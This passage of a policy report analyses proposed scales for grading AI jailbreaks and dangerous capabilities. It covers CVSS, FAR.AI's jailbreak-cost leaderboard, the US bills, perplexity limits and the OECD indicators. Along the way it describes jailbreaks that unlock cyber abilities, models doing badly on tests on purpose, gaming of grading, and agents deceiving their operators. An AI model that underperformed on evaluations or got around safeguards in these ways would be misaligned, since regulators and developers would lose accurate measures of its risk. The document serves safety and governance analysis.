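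That last rule applies to the June dispute. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak released only what other models could already do, which would make its capability gain zero. The administration's side maintained that it released the underlying model's full cyber abilities, which would probably put the gain close to the maximum. The scale could not have shown which account was right, but both sides could have seen from it that they needed to test how far the released abilities exceeded those of other models.

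### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. In two of its three hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw, which no other tool can do. In the third, someone gets a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated level 0, even though the model's output is the same.

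This is the right answer for someone deciding what to fix today. An attacker who has a scanner would lose nothing if the third jailbreak were blocked. Log4Shell is still dangerous on any unpatched machine, but the jailbroken model doesn't add to the danger.

The baseline also moves when rival developers improve their models, as it does for Amazon's cyber threshold. Anthropic uses a similar baseline for Fable's filters, which it designed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. Given AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier, a jailbreak that gives users access to a frontier model's hacking skills could drop to level 0 in about half a year, even if no one fixes it.

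A series of small gains could also go unnoticed. Suppose attackers' existing tools can do 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and scorers rate a jailbreak level 0 if it adds fewer than ten tasks. A newly jailbroken model can do 48, so the jailbreak is rated level 0. Once the method spreads, 48 becomes the baseline, and a jailbreak that lets a rival model do 56 is also rated level 0. After five such steps, attackers can do 80 tasks, twice as many as at the start, even though every jailbreak was rated level 0.

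A fixed baseline, like the 2023 one that Anthropic uses for novel weapons, would show that the fifth jailbreak was 40 tasks beyond the starting point. But as ordinary tools improved, nearly every jailbreak would eventually get a high score, which wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix first. Scorers could report levels against both the current baseline and a fixed one, and they need to date any level they report. The current baseline helps a regulator judge whether suspending one model would prevent much harm, and the fixed one shows how much more attackers can do than before.

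### Adding up the axes

The four scores are ranks based on verbal descriptions, and adding them treats a point on one axis as equal to a point on any other. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4. Jailbreak A greatly speeds up experts at many kinds of attack, but it is very hard to use and only one trusted researcher knows it, so it scores 4, 4, 0 and 0. Jailbreak B helps slightly with a few tasks, but it is easy to use and to find, so it scores 1, 1, 3 and 3. Both total 8 and get the same provisional level, even though A would be disastrous if it leaked and B is already a nuisance.

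Adding does make sense if the four factors multiply each other's effect on risk:

Risk = gain × breadth × ease × availability

log(Risk) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability)

If each point on any axis doubles the risk, the total score is a logarithm of the risk. A and B would then be equally serious, since each has eight doublings. Anthropic describes its scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests it intends something like this.

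However, a point may not increase risk by the same factor on every axis. If a point of capability gain multiplies the risk by five and a point on any other axis only doubles it, A comes to 5⁴ × 2⁴, or 10,000, and B to 5 × 2⁷, or 640. A would be about 16 times as serious as B despite having the same total. To estimate the real factors, researchers would need data on the harm that different jailbreaks have caused, and there is very little. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the last, but no one can confirm this without such data. Publishing the four scores beside the level would at least let a regulator tell A from B.

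The rule for zero gain fits the multiplication, since anything multiplied by zero is zero. Zeros on the other axes are different, because a jailbreak that works on a single flaw, or that only one person knows, can still do harm. But the rule also makes the rating very sensitive to the judgement of whether there is any gain. With the highest scores on the other three axes, a jailbreak with a gain of 1 scores 13 out of 16, while one with a gain of 0 is rated informational.

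### What the use of CVSS shows

Anthropic modeled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, a 2026 comparison of AI models, lists the main factors in CVSS, including how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what access it requires, and how it affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. A formula turns these ratings into a score from 0 to 10. The comparison used version 3.1 because the field had not fully adopted version 4.0. With both versions in use, a score is hard to interpret unless the scorer names the version.

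People who enter the same ratings into a formula get the same score, but they may still choose different ratings. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) examines this problem with language models as the scorers. One frontier model calculated every score correctly in the paper's examples, but in one of them the report's narrative still led the model to misjudge the flaw. Some ratings also depended on facts outside the report, and none of the remedies settled those. People rating capability gain are likely to have the same problem, because a report on one jailbreak doesn't establish what every rival tool can do.

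Organisations have also misused CVSS by treating severity as a measure of urgency. A severity score leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to them. US federal agencies long used the scores to set deadlines for fixing flaws, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since replaced this approach with a decision framework called SSVC, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The newsletter cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that predicting which flaws attackers will exploit within 30 days can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work.

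The newsletter's author has argued against CVSS-driven deadlines for years and is a founding member of AIVSS, another project to score AI vulnerabilities, so he isn't neutral. But the government's change of policy is good evidence that the deadlines worked badly. A regulator who suspended every model with a level 3 jailbreak could repeat the mistake. Anthropic's scale is better than a bare severity score because two of its axes concern how soon attackers could use the jailbreak. But it doesn't account for what the model is connected to, and the same jailbreak matters much more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

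### The cost of breaking a model's safeguards

FAR.AI, a safety non-profit in Berkeley, grades a model's safeguards as a whole instead of a single jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 chosen by an expert on each of four leading models. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of 72 harmful requests in one field, such as biology or hacking. They then estimated what an attacker with their tools would have to spend to find one by random search:

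| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | Universal jailbreaks from the expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For hacking alone, Grok's figure was $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement.

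A universal jailbreak of Gemini cost nearly five times as much to find as one of Grok, but this ratio doesn't measure how much safer Gemini is. Timm and colleagues warn that for attackers without their tools, the figures indicate relative difficulty, not actual price. They also did not measure how accurate the models' answers were or how much those answers would help an attacker. A weak model with poor filters would do badly on the leaderboard even if all its jailbreaks were at level 0 on Anthropic's scale.

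The zeros for Sol and Fable should also be read with caution. Finding nothing in 1,000 random tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, and the researchers deliberately left out some of the more powerful kinds of attack. Their automated graders also missed 23.6 percent of the successes that people identified. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90 percent of requests would appear to work on about 69 percent and wouldn't count as universal. Timm and colleagues argue that these misses don't change the ranking, which seems right given how large the differences are. But a state or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford $14,000, so even the best result here doesn't prove that a model is adequately protected.

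Gray Swan instead measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In its tests on chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 95 percent chance of breaking Gemini's safeguards and a 51 percent chance of breaking GPT's. Gemini's safeguards are about four times as likely to break on one attempt but less than twice as likely over 50, so a regulator would also need to know how many attempts an attacker can make before the developer closes the account.

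FAR.AI's results worsen the problem with a moving baseline. Attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so if the baseline includes what they can get from Grok for $24, a jailbreak that brings Fable up to Grok's level adds nothing. One company's poor safeguards would then make jailbreaks of its competitors' models look less severe.

### Who assigns the level

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, also in the style of CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. Competitors may find this proposal easier to accept because it comes from an industry body rather than one company and its partners.

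The Forum is made up of AI developers, so its backing of the scale is not independent. In June its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. xAI, which makes Grok and had the worst result on FAR.AI's leaderboard, did not belong to the group proposing the standard.

A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own product has a reason to score them low, since a high level could lead to a suspension. Anthropic's rule against lowering the provisional level guards against this only at the last step. A developer could still give low scores on the axes, or end the scoring at once by finding no capability gain, which was Anthropic's main argument in June. That argument may well have been correct, but the company making it shouldn't be the only one to judge it.

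When outside researchers report jailbreaks, developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act, according to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so he has direct experience of these disputes as well as a stake in them.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber suggests moving the scale to a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, the software security organisation behind AIVSS. That would help with the scale's wording, but somebody also has to check individual scores. The newsletter reports that CAISI independently verified how well Anthropic's new filter blocked Amazon's technique. CAISI also tests rival models, so it is well placed to check the capability gain, the score that developers and regulators are most likely to dispute.

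## Proposals for a common official scale

Developers write the capability levels in their own frameworks and are also drafting the jailbreak scale. Some American campaigners and politicians want the federal government to take over this work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy paper from November 2026, makes the case most directly. It argues that AI has "no common measuring stick", so regulators cannot set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts are unsure who is liable.

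### Federal hazard levels

Under this plan, NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan for putting them into practice.

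Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as bank examiners do at large banks. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether each model's safeguards match its risk. They would deal with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The new penalties for hiding known risks are aimed at companies that sell AI for military and intelligence work, so a company that misled only its civilian customers might not face them.

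The paper doesn't give the number of levels, the tests or the cut-offs, which are the hard part. Of the two existing scales it draws on, nuclear categories grade the hazard, while biosafety levels describe the protection around it, so the agencies would have to decide whether "level 3" describes an AI model or the safeguards it needs. They would also have no equivalent of a radiation dose from which to calculate the cut-offs.

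Six months is enough time to write definitions but probably not to build and validate tests for them. AISI spent five months building one cyber range, Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra then solved in every run. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' time horizons would triple while the agencies worked. The plan to check the levels against incidents is sensible, but it would work better for some risks than for others. The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test case for cyberattacks and loss of control, but biology has almost no comparable incidents.

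Embedded examiners would make the levels harder to game. Examiners who see the training data and test logs have a good chance of noticing if a developer trained a model on the test or ran the test half-heartedly. But examiners who spend years inside one company may come to share its views.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would give the government power over frontier models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, the date Targeted News Service gives. Senator Adam Schiff has proposed the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three:

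| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who sets the standards | The government | A new regulator in the Commerce Department runs the evaluation regime | A similar regulator, but with no binding federal safety standards |
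| Who can stop a release | The Commerce Secretary | The government, because every advanced model needs approval | The government |

Hashim and colleagues mention no graded capability levels in any of the three bills. A regulator could presumably write levels into its standards under the SAFE AI Act, or into its conditions for approval under the MONITOR Act. Until it did, officials could block a model without publishing what level of danger justifies blocking it, as they did in June. The bills would at least put that power in a statute. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes due process as well as "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

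The July version of the FRONTIER Act does have tiers, but they sort companies, not models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, sets them out:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also a published safety framework, registration and a yearly independent audit |
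| Very large | $5 billion and $10 billion | Also a licensed verifier that assesses the company continuously |

About five companies would be in the top tier. The tiers would be difficult to game because revenue is hard to fake, but they don't measure danger. A company with $4 billion in revenue would not need a licensed verifier even if its model were the best in the world at hacking. The developer of K, the hypothetical model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, would have no duties unless it had also trained a much bigger model.

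The verifier would judge whether a company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It also wouldn't assign a capability level. If the verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. In that version, a judge would have made the final decision and would have had to weigh the verifier's evidence without an official scale.

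The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or the inputs used to develop them, and require a specified amount of human oversight. This provision would need a scale more than any other in the Act. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could base a limit on inputs on computing power, which is easy to count. To limit growth in capabilities, it would need a measure with roughly equal steps, and METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration show how much the result depends on the choice of index.

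The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. At the current pace, the time horizon would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Any test Congress wrote into the bill now would be useless by then, which is a good reason to leave the tests to a regulator. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills, because the current Congress ends in early January.

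### Government testers or private ones

The bills differ most on who should do the testing, a dispute that is partly about whether good tests exist. The opinion piece in the Washington Examiner supports licensed private verifiers over paying CAISI to run the tests, "because the tests don't exist yet". Tests are missing for many dangerous capabilities, but private verifiers don't have them either. The argument works only if competing firms would invent better tests faster than a government centre would.

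The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* argues that private verifiers would do sound work, because each would build a track record and developers would avoid slow or incompetent ones. The Commerce Department could also revoke the licence of any verifier that did biased or shoddy work. However, developers have an equally good reason to avoid strict verifiers. Commerce could catch a lenient one only if it could check the results itself, and the think tank does want a strong government measurement centre alongside the private market.

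*Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes starting with binding government standards, enforced by the government's own examiners. Accredited private verifiers would join only once their market is robust enough to resist capture by the companies they check. The standards would be revised repeatedly, drawing on industry practice, government analysis and independent experts. In September, a month after publishing the framework, ARI and other organisations sent the Senate a joint letter, ARI (2026), asking for mandatory standards and audits and insisting that the government, not AI companies, should set the rules.

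Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October under which NIST would write standards that call for heavier oversight of systems with dangerous capabilities. The government and outside groups would both test models continuously. An aide told Roll Call that national security experts might suit tests of weapons design, while third parties might have the expertise to test whether agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). That division seems right, but it means that the grades in different fields would come from different people using different methods.

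In December, Microsoft joined the calls for compulsory testing. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release, because those models may have new capabilities and governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. The paper also proposes that outside scrutiny increase with risk.

Microsoft proposes a graded scale of government responses. A government would start by asking for more information and testing, move on to safeguards, monitoring and conditions on release, and if necessary restrict access to computing power or take stronger public control. Autonomous AI research would have its own graduated limits. Having these powers ready in advance would have helped in June, when officials went straight to export controls. But the scale doesn't specify which response a particular model warrants, so two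 officials with the same test results could choose different ones. Microsoft has a stake in these rules because it builds models and rents out computing power, though the duty it proposes would apply to its own most advanced models.

Other critics object to the form of federal regulation, not to testing. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), a response to Cantwell's framework, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal law helps consumers and industry only if it replaces the patchwork of state laws. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Even so, a common scale could reduce the cost he worries about, since California and Utah could attach different duties to level 3 without making a company run two sets of tests.

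### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

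Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Testers look up the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and calculate

Perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

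Perplexity has advantages over most of the tests that regulators might use. It costs little to measure, it needs no human graders, and two testers with the same model and passage get the same number. Testers can also use newly written text, which no model can have memorised. Perplexity falls quite predictably when developers train models on more text with more computing power, so a company could estimate in advance when its models would reach a limit.

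Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

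His objections look strong. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at its perplexity limit could keep improving its model. The limit would then slow training on text prediction and speed up reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, warns that models trained for high scores are learning to game the grading. Perplexity also doesn't reflect the effects of tools or token budgets, which make a large difference in cyber tests.

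A company could game its model's perplexity score. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 every time, its perplexity is 1.25. Its developer could adjust the output so that this probability drops to 0.5 and the rest is spread thinly over thousands of wrong tokens. The perplexity would rise to 2, making the model look weaker, but its first choice would still always be right, and anyone who used that choice would get the same text. A tester with full access to the probabilities could undo this particular trick. Per-token figures also depend on how a model splits up text. The adjusted model would give a six-token passage an overall probability of 1/64. If a second model gave the same passage the same probability but split it into two tokens, its perplexity would be 8, so testers would need to calculate the figure per character.

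A more basic problem for dangerous capabilities is that perplexity is an average over all the text in the test, and very little ordinary text is about virology or exploits. If one token in a thousand comes from virology papers and a model halves its perplexity on those papers, its overall perplexity falls by about 0.07 percent. Testers could use only virology papers, but that would measure how well a model predicts such papers, which is quite different from whether it can help a novice in a laboratory.

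Human ability isn't an obvious limit either. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) found that even a small version of GPT-3 predicted text better than people did, years before any model could take over a corporate network. Perplexity may be a useful early signal of general progress, roughly as training compute is, but it can't show which models need cyber or biological safeguards. Companies could still agree on limits using a different measure.

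### The OECD's capability indicators

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, already has official scales of AI ability. It published them as the AI Capability Indicators in 2025, after about five years of work with outside experts. The nine scales cover the following abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Experts describe five levels for each scale in words, with level 5 the closest to full human ability. The OECD rated the leading AI systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on each scale.

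The indicators are meant to help governments anticipate changes in work and education, and they suit that purpose better than they would suit decisions about releases. They describe the state of AI as a whole, not individual products. Their levels also don't correspond to danger. An AI system that scores poorly on physical manipulation may still be able to hack a bank. A system that moves up a level in social interaction could become a better tutor without adding much to any catastrophic risk, though it might also become better at fraud.

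To grade danger, the OECD would have to write new scales for hacking, weapons and evading control, and tie each level to a consequence. Its work so far does show that an intergovernmental body can publish levels that a non-specialist understands, but that work took ten times as long as the November framework allows.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it measures | Who sets the grades | What a grade triggers | Easiest way to game it |
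| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard levels | Danger in three fields, by tests not yet chosen | Federal agencies | Required safeguards | Do badly on purpose, though examiners are on site |
| SAFE AI Act | Compliance with government standards, and possibly growth in capabilities | CAISI and the Commerce Department | A block on release, or limits on growth | Choose models that flatter the growth rate |
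| July FRONTIER Act | Training compute, revenue and spending | Congress | Reports, audits or a licensed verifier | Stay under the compute limit |
| Microsoft's ladder | Risk, as officials judge it | Governments | Anything from questions to public control | Persuade the officials |
| Perplexity limits | Prediction of text | AI companies, by agreement | Proof of adequate safeguards | Flatten the probabilities, or switch to reinforcement learning |
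| OECD indicators | General abilities | The OECD and its experts | Nothing | No reason to |

The July FRONTIER Act and perplexity limits are the two proposals with the easiest measurements, but they are also the least informative about danger. Nobody has yet worked out how to measure the hazard levels, which would be the most informative.

### One scale or several

The best argument for one official scale is consistency. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes a shared set of risk levels with actions fixed in advance for each, because otherwise one laboratory could pause a model while another released a similar one. This has nearly happened in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's policy has thresholds and Anthropic's has none. Shared levels would also help governments use each other's results. Microsoft wants countries to agree on compatible test specifications and evaluator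 qualifications, and to accept credible foreign assessments that use equivalent methods.

Critics can reply that governments would be standardising something that doesn't exist yet. In June OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The evaluator in the plan couldn't block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan's main requirements rely on evaluation methods, metrics and certified assessors that nobody has developed, and that it compresses years of work into single sentences. This objection applies with more force to a six-month deadline for hazard levels.

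A bad official standard can also last a long time. The Department of Energy's 1992 standard left organ doses out of its explanation, and later documents repeated the omission. Officials would face similar pressure to keep a poor AI scale, since companies would have built their compliance programmes around it. The revision cycles ARI proposes would help, especially if every level carried a date and a version number.

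Waiting also has drawbacks, because officials are already restricting models without any published level, as they did with GPT-5.6. The risk of setting standards too early is a strong reason not to write tests into law, but a much weaker reason not to publish provisional levels for cybersecurity, where the tests are fairly good.

An official number may also look more exact than it is. A government that converted METR's very wide interval for Opus 4.6 into "level 3" would hide the uncertainty from everyone who saw only the label. Companies whose models fell below a legal threshold could advertise the low level as proof of safety, although a low score is weak evidence of safety. They might also tell a court that they had done everything level 2 required. Publishing the interval with the level would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a company's legal duties would still depend on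 which side of the threshold its model was placed.

Once a level carries duties, developers will aim for the level below. The scale works as intended if a company gets there by removing its model's ability to write exploits, but not if it only teaches the model to do badly on the official exercises. Examiners can usually distinguish the two cases by using fresh private tasks. A subtler way to avoid a higher grade is to divide a capability between products. One model might be excellent at finding flaws and another at exploiting them. Both could be graded level 2, even though an attacker who used them together would get what a level 3 model provides. Examiners would therefore have to grade combinations of models that people can easily connect.

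These objections apply to separate scales too. The strongest argument against a single overall grade is that danger in one field says little about danger in another:

| Hypothetical model | Cyber | Biology | Loss of control | Average | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging gives V and W the same overall grade, though V may be able to take over a well-defended network. Using the highest level as the overall grade separates them, but if that grade determined the safeguards, V's developer would have to install the strictest biological filters on a model with no knowledge of virology. Loss of control is especially unsuited to an overall grade because it depends on propensity as well as capability, and more training could change V's propensity without changing what it can do.

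Separate scales avoid this, and they let regulators start with cybersecurity instead of waiting for biology. But "level 3" in one field may not be as serious as "level 3" in another. To make them equal, someone would have to convert both into expected harm, and there isn't enough evidence to do that for biology. A workable compromise would be to base the safeguards in each field on the level in that field, and to base how closely the government watches the company on the highest level in any field. V's developer would then need strong cyber safeguards and a resident examiner, but no virology filter.
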